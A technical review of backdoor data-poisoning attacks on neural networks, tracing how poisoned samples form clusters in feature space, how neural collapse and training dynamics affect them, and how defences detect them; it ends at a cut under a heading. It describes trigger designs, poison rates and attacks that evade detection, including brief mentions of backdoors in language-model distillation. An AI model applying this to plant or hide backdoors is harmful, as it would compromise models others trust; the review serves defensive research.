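# The poisoned-sample cluster in backdoored neural networks, from the first epochs of training to later fine-tuning

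## Poisoned samples in feature space, and what neural collapse means

A backdoor attack makes a neural network give an answer chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The network behaves normally on other inputs. The attacker often needs no access to the network and can instead add doctored examples to its training data, which is called data poisoning. Whoever trains the network on that data then builds in the backdoor without knowing it.

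In the feature space of a backdoored network, poisoned examples tend to cluster together, apart from the clean examples that share their label. Defenders have used this cluster since 2018 to find and delete poisoned data. But long training tends to pull all examples with the same label towards a single point, a well-documented effect called neural collapse. If the collapse is complete, the poisoned examples can no longer form a separate cluster. The cluster appears at some stage of training, and later training may preserve it, shrink it or merge it into the class whose label it bears.

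### A sticker on a stop sign

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set the pattern for most later work. They copied randomly chosen training images from MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They added one bright pixel, or a small pattern of pixels, to the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies a label of their choice, and added them to the training set. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. They then trained a small convolutional network on the mixture. Across all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one, the single-pixel backdoor raised the error on ordinary test digits by at most 0.17 percentage points. When the pixel was added to test digits, the network gave the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time.

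The same method also worked on photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and stop signs carrying it were falsely labelled as speed-limit signs. The network misclassified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network with no backdoor. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

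A poisoned sample is a training example that carries the trigger and the attacker's label, and the class with that label is the target class. A triggered input is any input with the trigger added, including images that were not in the training data. The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered inputs from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. In a clean-label attack, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) contrast with the BadNets kind in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, the attacker leaves labels unchanged and poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so someone who checks each image against its label finds nothing wrong.

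### Penultimate features

In an image classifier, the layers before the last turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, called the penultimate features. The last layer is linear and has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$. It gives each class the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$, and the network picks the class with the largest score.

Two images get the same label as long as both fall in the region where that class has the top score, even if they are far apart within it. A stop sign with a sticker can therefore be classified as a speed-limit sign without landing among the real speed-limit signs. In one of their traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired if and only if the trigger was present. Neurons like these feed the layers above them, so triggered and clean images are likely to have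 different features even when they get the same label.

### The cluster as a way to find poison

Two methods from 2018 turned this into a defence. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data, pass the training images through it again, and record the activations of the last hidden layer. For each label, they compress the activations to ten dimensions and split them with 2-means, an algorithm that sorts points into two groups around two centres. On MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, the split put 99.97% of images on the correct side. The same procedure on raw pixels was 58.6% accurate, so the separation is learned by the network rather than already visible in the images.

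The algorithm always splits a class into two groups, even when the class contains no poison, so the defender still has to decide whether the split reflects poisoning. One test compares the sizes of the groups. Clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, whereas a class with 15% poison typically split 85 to 15. Another test uses the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.15 or more, with some overlap. Both tests treat the smaller group as the poison, so they assume that the attacker has poisoned less than half the class. Chen and colleagues preferred to train a new network without one of the groups and see whether it assigned the omitted images to another class, a check that does not depend on group size.

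They attribute the separation to the network using different features to assign the two groups the same label. The network recognises a clean 7 by the features of a 7. It recognises a poisoned 6 by the features of a 6 together with the trigger, and since it must still tell clean 6s from clean 7s, it cannot discard the difference between the digits. In their plots, the poisoned samples do lie close to clean images of their original class.

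Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a direction instead of a pair of clusters. They used CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 5,000 small colour training photographs each. For each label, they subtracted the mean feature vector, found the direction along which the features varied most, and scored each image by its squared position along that direction. They then deleted the highest-scoring images and retrained from scratch. In one run with 500 poisoned images, the deletion missed 7, and the attack success rate after retraining fell from 89.8% to 1.5%. They took the features from the second-to-last residual unit, slightly below the penultimate layer, because deletion worked best there.

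There is some dispute about how general the separation is. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case where poisoned and clean features do not separate well, although Tran and colleagues included single pixels among their triggers and removed nearly all the poison. The choice of statistic may explain part of this disagreement, since Tran and colleagues also found that the two groups overlapped when compared only by the length of their feature vectors. The separation is common across attacks, but Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that suppress it in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

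Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both examine a network after training, so neither method can show in which epoch (pass through the training data) the cluster formed.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of network on seven image datasets and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. They call this stretch the terminal phase of training. It begins when the training error first reaches zero, which in practice they took to mean 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% on ImageNet), because a network can fail to memorise a few mislabelled images. During this phase the loss keeps falling, the features keep moving, and four regularities emerge.

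- NC1, variability collapse: the features of each class shrink towards their class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as that symmetry allows. With $C$ classes the cosine between any two of them tends to $-1/(C-1)$. The name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- NC3: the classifier's weight vectors line up with the class means, up to an overall scale.
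- NC4: the classifier ends up choosing whichever class has the nearest mean.

NC1 matters most for a poisoned cluster. Write $h_{i,c}$ for the features of the $i$-th training image in class $c$, $\mu_c$ for the mean of that class and $\mu_G$ for the mean over everything. Two covariance matrices then describe the spread within classes and between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

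Variability collapse means $\Sigma_W \to 0$. The quantity that Papyan and colleagues plot is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $\dagger$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse when a matrix has none. The division by $\Sigma_B$ is there because the scale of the features drifts during training. If every feature vector doubled in length, $\Sigma_W$ would quadruple although nothing about the classification had changed, and the ratio would stay put. It amounts to noise over signal, in a frame that allows comparison between epochs.

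In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained plain networks with six hidden layers, and NC1 on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.3 at initialisation to 0.034 at the end of training. They also split a class randomly into two halves, computed the correlations between hidden units on each half, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. This distance grew while NC1 fell. Correlation ignores scale, so the distance can grow even as the class shrinks to a point. Units that become inactive for whole classes complicate the result, but the pattern remained after a correction for them.

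Complete collapse is a limit, and many networks stop well short of it. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the within-to-between ratio in Papyan and colleagues' plots at around $10^{-4}$ for MNIST but above 1 for ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 on two image and two text datasets where networks often fail on particular subgroups. NC1 dropped during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps.

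A second restriction is that collapse on training data may not extend to test data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured the two separately and found that with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the training features collapsed but the test features did not. Neural collapse therefore applies directly to poisoned samples, which the network trains on, and much less to new triggered inputs. Their version of the conjecture for training data is that, in any training set with at least two labels, each example's features converge to a point that depends only on its label. They state it informally and know of exceptions, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10, but as worded it includes poisoned training sets.

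### What collapse would do to the gap

Within the target class, let the poison share $p$ be the fraction of training samples that carry the trigger. Let $m_{\text{clean}}$ and $m_{\text{poison}}$ be the mean features of the clean and poisoned samples, and let $S_{\text{clean}}$ and $S_{\text{poison}}$ be the covariances of those features. The gap is the length $\|d\|$ of the vector $d = m_{\text{poison}} - m_{\text{clean}}$.

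The mean of the whole class is $m = (1-p)\,m_{\text{clean}} + p\,m_{\text{poison}} = m_{\text{clean}} + p\,d$. Seen from $m$, the clean group is centred at $-p\,d$ and the poisoned group at $(1-p)\,d$. The spread of each group around $m$ is its own covariance plus the contribution of that offset:

$$\text{clean: } S_{\text{clean}} + p^2\,dd^\top, \qquad \text{poisoned: } S_{\text{poison}} + (1-p)^2\,dd^\top .$$

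Weighting the two by $1-p$ and $p$ and adding gives a coefficient of $(1-p)p^2 + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$ on $dd^\top$, so the covariance of the target class is

$$\Sigma_{\text{target}} = (1-p)\,S_{\text{clean}} + p\,S_{\text{poison}} + p(1-p)\,dd^\top .$$

Tran and colleagues derive the same decomposition in an appendix. The algebra holds for any two subgroups with the same label, poisoned or not.

None of the three terms can be negative in any direction, so they cannot cancel. If the whole covariance goes to zero while $p$ stays fixed, each term goes to zero separately, and that includes the last. Complete collapse forces $d = 0$. Taking the trace also gives a bound along the way:

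$$\|d\|^2 \le \frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{target}}}{p(1-p)} .$$

The squared gap between the poisoned and clean means can be at most 4 times the total variance of the class when half the class is poisoned, and about 100 times when 1% is. A small poisoned group can therefore be much farther from the clean samples without adding much to the variance.

Averaging over all classes makes the gap between poisoned and clean samples even harder to detect. Suppose 500 poisoned images join the 5,000 clean ones in a CIFAR-10 class, every class has collapsed perfectly apart from this gap, and the gap is as long as the typical distance from a class mean to the overall mean. Hui and colleagues measure collapse as the average squared distance of an image from its class mean, divided by the average squared distance of a class mean from the overall mean. Here that ratio is about 0.009, which would usually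 be read as thorough collapse despite the gap. A gap perpendicular to all the differences between class means also adds nothing to NC1, however long it is, because the formula's pseudo-inverse drops every direction in which the class means do not differ. A low NC1 is therefore weaker evidence that the poisoned and clean samples have merged than $\Sigma_W = 0$ would be, and only measuring the gap directly can show whether they have.

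### A shrinking gap that stays visible

No real training run reaches the limit, and before the limit a detector depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread within each group. Suppose that between two epochs the gap, the spread of the clean group and the spread of the poisoned group all shrink tenfold. The target class's covariance falls by a factor of 100, which looks like collapse in progress, but the two groups are as easy to tell apart as before. If the spreads shrink faster than the gap, the groups become easier to tell apart. For example, a gap of 10 with a spread of 2 in each group is a separation of 5 spreads, while a gap of 1 with a spread of 0.05 is a separation of 20. So the same cluster can be merging into the class in absolute terms while getting sharper in relative terms.

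The separability condition behind Spectral Signatures is a statement about the relative gap. Tran and colleagues assume that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction and that the poison share, which they write as $\varepsilon$, is below one half. If

$$\|d\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

then the groups are what they call $\varepsilon$-spectrally separable. That means there is a threshold on the distance from the class mean, measured along the direction of greatest variance, such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean samples lie beyond it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned samples lie within it. The proof goes through the decomposition above. When $d$ is long enough, the $dd^\top$ term dominates the covariance and drags the direction of greatest variance towards $d$. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution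 can lie many standard deviations from its mean, then keeps most of each group on its own side of the threshold.

The condition depends only on the ratio $\|d\|/\sigma$, which must be at least $\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$, or 8.1 for 500 poisoned images among 5,500. It is sufficient but not necessary, and a rough calculation from the paper's own measurements shows that a much smaller gap may still be usable. When Tran and colleagues added trigger-bearing aeroplanes to the bird class, the class mean moved by 6.2. Poison moves the mean by $p\,d$, so with 500 aeroplanes, the dose at which this backdoor became effective, the gap was about 68. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 17 along their widest direction, if the singular values in the table are those of the centred feature matrix. The gap was therefore about 4 standard deviations, half of what the condition requires, yet the deletion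 step missed at most 7 of the 500 poisoned images in every ResNet run at this dose.

### How small is the small cluster?

Papers usually report the poisoning rate, the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned. The geometry depends on the poison share, the fraction of the target class that is poisoned, which is much larger because all the poisoned samples are in that class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a rate of 1% means 500 poisoned images. If the attacker takes them from the other nine classes, they join 5,000 clean images in the target class, and the share is about 9%. At a rate of 10%, the target class has 5,000 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, so the share is 50%.

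| Poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned images | Poison share $p$ | Weight of the gap, $p(1-p)$ | Gap that satisfies the separability condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 1% | 0.01 | 25σ |
| 1% | 500 | 9% | 0.08 | 8.1σ |
| 5% | 2,500 | 33% | 0.22 | 4.2σ |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50% | 0.25 | condition does not apply |

For $C$ classes of equal size and a poisoning rate $r$, the poisoned share of the target class is $Cr/(1+Cr)$. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes of 500 images, a rate of 1% is enough to fill half the target class. In clean-label attacks no image changes class, so on CIFAR-10 the target class keeps its 5,000 images, and a rate of 10% would mean poisoning all of them. Clean-label rates may instead be given as a fraction of the target class, which makes them look ten times larger on CIFAR-10. Rates for label-changing attacks are also calculated in different ways. Tran and colleagues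 describe 500 added images as 10%, counting against the 5,000 clean images of the target label, but by the definition above the poisoning rate is about 1%.

When half the class is poisoned, the phrase "the poisoned cluster" is misleading because the class has two equal parts. The gap between them then contributes most to the covariance, and its direction is easiest to find. But the Spectral Signatures score depends on distance from the class mean, which by the algebra above is $p\|d\|$ for the clean group and $(1-p)\|d\|$ for the poisoned group. The poisoned group is about ten times as far from the mean at a 9% share, but at 50% the distances are equal and the score cannot be used to identify the poisoned group. The size test in Activation Clustering also fails at 50%, because the two groups are the same size.

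Papyan and colleagues showed neural collapse in networks trained on balanced classes without data augmentation. Their results do not necessarily apply to CIFAR-10 poisoned at a 10% rate, where the target class is twice the size of the others.

### Reading t-SNE plots

Much of the published evidence about poisoned clusters consists of t-SNE plots, which are two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional points. t-SNE chooses a neighbourhood width for each point so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, set by a parameter called perplexity. It uses these widths to convert distances into neighbour probabilities, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near.

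When groups are compact and far enough apart, a t-SNE plot provably separates them. In Huang and colleagues' plots for CIFAR-10, the poisoned samples formed their own cluster after ordinary supervised training, under both BadNets and a clean-label attack. After training without labels, they lay among images of their true class. This comparison concerns which samples are near each other, which a t-SNE plot can show, and it suggests that training on the labels creates the cluster.

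t-SNE plots do not reliably show distances. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) uses small examples to show that the size of a cluster on the page is meaningless and that the space between clusters can be too. In one example, 500 points of random noise form convincing clumps at a perplexity of 2. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that for any plot with clean, well-separated clusters, there are datasets with arbitrarily weak separation that produce exactly the same plot. Multiplying all the distances in a dataset by a constant also leaves the plot unchanged, because the neighbourhood widths adjust to match. If the gap and spread in a target class both shrink a thousandfold, the plot stays the same. Two t-SNE plots from different epochs therefore cannot show whether the gap has shrunk.

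A missing cluster in a t-SNE plot also doesn't prove that the poisoned samples have merged with the class. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent and well outside the normal range, and t-SNE scattered the fraudulent records among the rest. Principal component analysis, which projects the data linearly onto its directions of greatest variance, kept most of them apart. A 0.1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 produces the same share of poisoned samples in the target class, 50 in 5,050. Bergam and colleagues could also make two real clusters of 200 points each disappear from a t-SNE plot by adding a single point at the overall mean. At low poison shares, a plot in which the poisoned samples blend into the class is therefore weak evidence of a merger until someone has measured the gap and the spread in the original feature space.

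## How fast poisoned samples are learned in the first epochs

Training already computes a loss for every image, so the loss is the easiest record of when a network learns its poisoned samples. For an image with label $y$, the usual cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to $y$. The loss is about 2.3 when the network gives ten classes equal probability, and close to zero when it is confident and correct.

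### Loss curves for nine attacks

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, plotted the average loss on poisoned and clean training images separately. They trained a WideResNet-16-1, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks in turn, each with a 10% poisoning rate. The triggers ranged from the fixed grid of BadNets to patterns blended over the whole picture (Blend) or generated separately for each image (Dynamic). Under all nine attacks, the poisoned loss fell faster than the clean loss in the first few epochs, and under six it was almost zero after two of the 100 epochs. When they varied the BadNets poisoning rate between 1% and 10%, the poisoned loss fell faster at higher rates.

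They argue that networks fit poisoned samples early because a trigger is one explicit cue for one label, while ordinary classes contain hard images that take many epochs to fit. An attack that poisons little data needs a cue that the network learns easily, so they regard early fitting as a weakness that comes with an effective attack.

The three slower attacks were SIG, FC and LBA. SIG overlays a sinusoidal signal on images that already have the target label. FC (feature collision) and LBA (latent backdoor attack) optimise their poisoned samples against a network's internal features. Li and colleagues do not explain the three cases individually, but they say that weaker attacks take longer, and these three had the lowest attack success rates of the nine. Weakness is a plausible reason for FC, which had a rate of 88.5%. SIG and LBA had rates above 99%, so something else probably contributed.

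Li and colleagues suggest that SIG's signal mingles with the background and resembles patterns in clean photographs, which would make it less distinctive. However, they say the same of Blend, whose loss fell within two epochs. SIG also leaves labels unchanged, so the network can partly fit the poisoned images from their ordinary content, relying less on the trigger. CL, the other clean-label attack in the experiment, adds adversarial noise as well as a grid. If the noise makes the ordinary content harder to use, that could explain why CL was learned quickly. FC and LBA were probably learned more slowly because their poisoned images are made to resemble other images in feature space, which makes the pattern less conspicuous.

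### Why deleting low-loss images was not enough

Li and colleagues found that deleting the images with the lowest loss after about five epochs is an ineffective defence, partly because the loss curves are averages and some poisoned images keep a high loss. An average of 0.01 over 5,000 poisoned images could include 72 with a loss of 0.69, which is high enough for the network to misclassify them. The Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the few that remain after deletion may be enough. Deleting later does not help either, because after about epoch 20 many clean images also have a low loss.

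They therefore changed the training loss to keep the two groups apart. For the first 20 epochs, the network minimises

$$\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\,\ell, \qquad \gamma = 0.5 .$$

The method that Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent trains on an image normally while its loss is above 0.5. Once the loss drops below 0.5, the sign of the gradient flips and training pushes the loss back up. This holds most clean images near the threshold, but the losses of poisoned images fall too quickly to be held there.

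"Anti-Backdoor Learning" isolated the 1% of training images with the lowest loss at epoch 20. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, only 26% of the isolated images were poisoned after ordinary training, compared with 10% for a random draw, but 100% were poisoned after training with local gradient ascent. On an ImageNet subset, the figures were 21% and 100%. In the last epochs, the network was trained to increase its loss on the isolated images, and the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 3.0%.

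*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) also reports that some clean images end training with a loss as low as that of poisoned images, but that most low-loss images are poisoned. In both studies, low loss helps to rank suspect images, but how much it helps depends on the training procedure and on when the defender measures the loss.

### What a low loss implies about the features

The loss curves date the learning of the trigger. They do not date the poisoned cluster, because the loss contains little information about where an image lies in feature space. In terms of the penultimate features $h(x)$ and the classifier's weights and biases,

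$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{c \ne y} e^{-m_c}\Big), \qquad m_c = \langle w_y - w_c,\, h(x)\rangle + b_y - b_c .$$

Here $m_c$ is the lead of label $y$ over class $c$. If the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, every lead is positive, so the image is on its label's side of every decision boundary. A loss near zero means all the leads are large.

The features affect the loss only through the differences $w_y - w_c$. With ten classes there are nine such differences, and the penultimate layer of a WideResNet-16-1 has 64 features, so an image's features can change in at least 55 dimensions without changing its loss. Poisoned images with almost no loss could therefore lie among the clean target images or far from them.

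A high loss on the poisoned images does not show whether they have formed a cluster. Before the network learns a label-changing trigger, they probably lie with their original classes, separate from the clean target images but scattered over several classes. They could form a cluster before, during or after their move into the target region.

Two images with the same label and identical penultimate-layer features must have the same loss, so if poisoned images and clean images of the target class differ in loss, they also differ in features. At epoch 2, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero under most attacks, but the loss on clean images was not. If the target class's clean images had a loss typical of clean images, the poisoned images already had different features by then. But they may not have formed a separate cluster. They might have been deep inside the same cluster as the clean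 target images, some of which were still close to a decision boundary.

Li and colleagues also compared their method with Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which both look for a separate group in the features. Both isolated the poison well for BadNets and Trojan and poorly for Blend, Dynamic, SIG and CL. For three of those four, almost all the loss on poisoned samples had gone by epoch 2, so quick learning did not guarantee a cluster that these methods could find. The poisoned and clean groups may still have been separate, since both methods work best when poison is a minority of the target class, and label-changing poison at a 10% rate fills half of it. Finding out when the cluster forms requires recording the features during training, as *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) does with internal representations.

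### A race between the trigger and the class features

Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out when a network learns the trigger before it learns the classes. They studied a two-layer network that sorts images into two classes. Each image consists of patches, one of which contains one of $K$ orthogonal class features of length $\|u\|$, while the rest contain noise. The attacker replaces a noise patch with a trigger $v$ and switches the label.

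Let $g$ be the overlap between one of the network's filters and the trigger, and $r$ the poisoning rate. Early in training, when overlaps are small, the activation function is cubic, so its slope is proportional to $g^2$. Leaving out constants, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dg}{dt} \approx r\,\|v\|^2 g^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g(t) = \frac{g(0)}{1 - t/T_v}, \qquad T_v = \frac{1}{r\,\|v\|^2 g(0)} .$$

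The overlap grows slowly at first and then very quickly as $t$ approaches $T_v$, which serves as the learning time. With random initial weights of scale $\sigma_0$, the starting overlap $g(0)$ is about $\sigma_0\|v\|$, and $T_v$ is therefore about $1/(r\sigma_0\|v\|^3)$. The same calculation applies to a class feature, except that each one appears in only a fraction $1/K$ of the images. Its learning time $T_u$ is about $K/(\sigma_0\|u\|^3)$ when the poisoning rate is small. The ratio of the two is

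$$\frac{T_v}{T_u} \approx \frac{1}{rK}\left(\frac{\|u\|}{\|v\|}\right)^3 .$$

Suppose there are 100 class features and the trigger is as long as each of them. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the trigger appears as often as any one feature, so the network learns them equally fast. At 10%, it learns the trigger in a tenth of the time. Doubling the trigger's length cuts that time by another factor of eight. The trigger has an advantage because it is the same in every poisoned image, while the evidence for a class is divided among many features.

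Li and Liu prove a version of this result that includes noise, assuming that the trigger is orthogonal to the class features and that the poison is a small part of the data. The proof covers only attacks that change labels, which excludes SIG. In their experiments on 10,000 MNIST images, raising the poisoning rate from 2% to 10% halved the time the attack success rate took to rise above 95% and stay there, whereas the formula predicts a fivefold reduction.

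They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate. The network learned the trigger early. For the first five epochs, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster than the loss on clean samples and produced larger gradients. In the trained network, the features of most triggered test images and most clean target-class images pointed in opposite directions along the main axis of variation. These features come only from the trained network, so they don't show when the two groups separated.

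The formula also implies that a stronger trigger can make up for less poison. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be 4.6 times as strong to be learned in the same time. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, found a similar trade-off for how well the attack works after training. For the same reduction in poison, a model that adapts its features to the data needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong, and a linear model needs one 10 times as strong. Their theory covers only the trained model, so it doesn't predict learning time.

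Once the network fits the poisoned images, they have less influence on further training, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores shrinks along with $1-p_y$. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) models the backdoor's contribution to training in this way, as a rise, a peak and a decay. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) finds a related effect in trained solutions. If the trigger in the training data is very strong, the model fits the poisoned samples so easily that the loss does little to increase its reliance on the trigger direction, and the attack success rate, tested with a trigger of fixed strength, declines. The poisoned features can still move after the gradient shrinks, since neural collapse also takes place when the losses are already small.

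### Slow triggers and high poisoned losses

Some backdoors take most of the training run to appear. In on-policy distillation, a student language model trains on its own outputs, guided by a teacher model's predictions. In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026), one student trained with 3% poison had an attack success rate near zero at epoch 8 and about 81% at epoch 16. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) reports the same long dormant period and sudden rise for triggers in images, with the timing of the rise varying between random seeds. In Li and Liu's equation, the overlap also grows slowly at first, having only doubled halfway to $T_v$, and $T_v$ depends on the overlap's random starting value. They derived the equation for a very different kind of training, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

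In ordinary supervised training, too, poisoned samples are sometimes not learned faster than clean ones. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, recorded losses on CIFAR-10 for a backdoor that works only on images from one source class. To build such a backdoor, the attacker also adds images from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to learn the trigger in combination with the class. The poisoned and clean losses overlapped, and the poisoned loss was often higher.

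Under Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, the loss on poisoned samples stayed higher than the loss on clean samples throughout 400 epochs. The attack poisoned 25 images, a poisoning rate of 0.05%, and still reached a success rate of 98.0%. A defence that flags samples with low loss would miss these images, and their loss would not reliably indicate when the backdoor started working.

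### Loss histories in the frequency domain

Gao and colleagues built TellTale, a detector that uses each image's losses over many epochs. It keeps only the epochs after the validation loss has levelled off, which for BadNets on a ResNet-18 meant the last 28 of 120. A small recurrent network compresses each loss history, and a Fourier transform converts the result into the amplitudes and phases of its fluctuations. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, then identifies dense groups and outliers.

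With BadNets at a 1% poisoning rate, TellTale found 99.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. The Fourier transform was essential. Without it, detection fell to 83.3% and false alarms rose to 40.1%. Discarding the early epochs helped as well:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Poison found, all epochs | Poison found, after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, any source class | 90.2% | 99.9% |
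| BadNets, one source class | 89.0% | 97.3% |
| Narcissus | 84.0% | 96.0% |

Loss histories therefore do not differ most reliably in the early drop that Li and colleagues observed. Under WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image, TellTale missed 67 poisoned images, and the network did not assign 40 of them to the target class. Those 40 were outside the target region, so they could not have been part of a poisoned cluster inside it.

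TellTale clusters samples by their loss histories, so its clusters are not the same as clusters in feature space. Still, a difference in loss that lasts after convergence would rule out a complete merger of poisoned and clean target images, because identical features would give identical losses. But this inference needs a comparison within the target class, and Gao and colleagues compared the poisoned images with clean images from every class. A lasting difference also would not show the size of the gap between the two groups, since a detector that responds to patterns of fluctuation might pick up a very small gap.

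## Four attacks followed from the first epoch to convergence

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) provides the most direct record of a network's features during backdoor training. The researchers mapped the last hidden layer at successive stages of training under BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the label-consistent attack (CL above), here with its trigger pattern in the corners of the image. The features of the poisoned samples developed differently under each attack.

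### The network and the poison

Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs without data augmentation. For BadNets, Blend and WaNet, they added the trigger to 10% of the images in every class and labelled all of these images as class 0, aeroplanes. The target class therefore holds 4,500 clean aeroplanes and 5,000 poisoned images, 500 of which are also aeroplanes. These counts are consistent with the paper's label entropy of 2.266 nats. Poisoned images make up 53% of the target class, so the "poisoned cluster" in the plots is the larger part of its class. For the label-consistent attack, they poisoned 25% of the target class, or 1,250 images, although one passage gives the figure as 10%.

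Liu and colleagues modified a ResNet-18 to add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 after the activations in each residual block, both during and after training. Their main measurements are meaningless without this noise. To keep test accuracy above 90% despite it, they used smaller filters in the first layer and removed an early pooling step.

### Why the measurements need noise

The paper tracks two quantities separately for each class. The first, $I(X;T)$, is the mutual information between an image $X$ and its features $T$ in the last hidden layer. It measures, in nats, how much knowing the features reduces uncertainty about which image was the input. The second, $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, is the mutual information between the features and the class probabilities that the network outputs. Using the true label instead would always give zero, because the label is constant within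 a class.

In a network without noise, practically every image has its own feature vector, so the exact features identify the image no matter how close together the vectors lie. For the 9,500 images in the target class, $I(X;T)$ would stay at $\log 9{,}500$, or 9.2 nats, throughout training. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues used this argument against earlier studies that had sorted neurons' outputs into bins and reported that information fell during training. Those studies supported a theory, reviewed in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), that ordinary training by itself compresses the input while keeping what predicts the label. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the binned measurements had really tracked how tightly the features cluster.

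With noise, two images become indistinguishable once their feature vectors are close enough together relative to the noise. $I(X;T)$ is then roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable clusters. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron with four inputs, three with one label and one with the other. At the start, all four outputs coincide and the information is zero. Training spreads them out, and the information rises. Then the three outputs with the same label meet again at one end of the neuron's range, and the information dips each time one of them joins the others. If the noise is much larger, the three are indistinguishable throughout, so the information only rises.

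The two groups in a poisoned class complicate this picture. Let $B$ record whether an image carries the trigger, and let $p$ be the poison share, as before. The image determines $B$, so the chain rule for mutual information splits the total for the target class into three parts:

$$I(X;T) = I(B;T) + (1-p)\,I_{\text{clean}} + p\,I_{\text{poison}} .$$

$I_{\text{poison}}$ depends on how spread out the poisoned samples are, not on how far they lie from the clean aeroplanes. Only $I(B;T)$ depends on the separation between the two groups. It is zero when they overlap completely, and it cannot exceed the entropy of the split, which is 0.69 nats at a 53% share. Once the groups no longer overlap under the noise, moving them further apart does not increase $I(B;T)$.

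Liu and colleagues divide training into four phases by the shape of the $I(X;T)$ curve. In early learning, the curve climbs as the network picks up features. The transition phase lies around the curve's peak. In the compression phase, the curve declines as images of the same class draw together, and in final convergence it levels off. None of these phases is defined to match the terminal phase of neural collapse.

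### BadNets: an early cluster that subdivides

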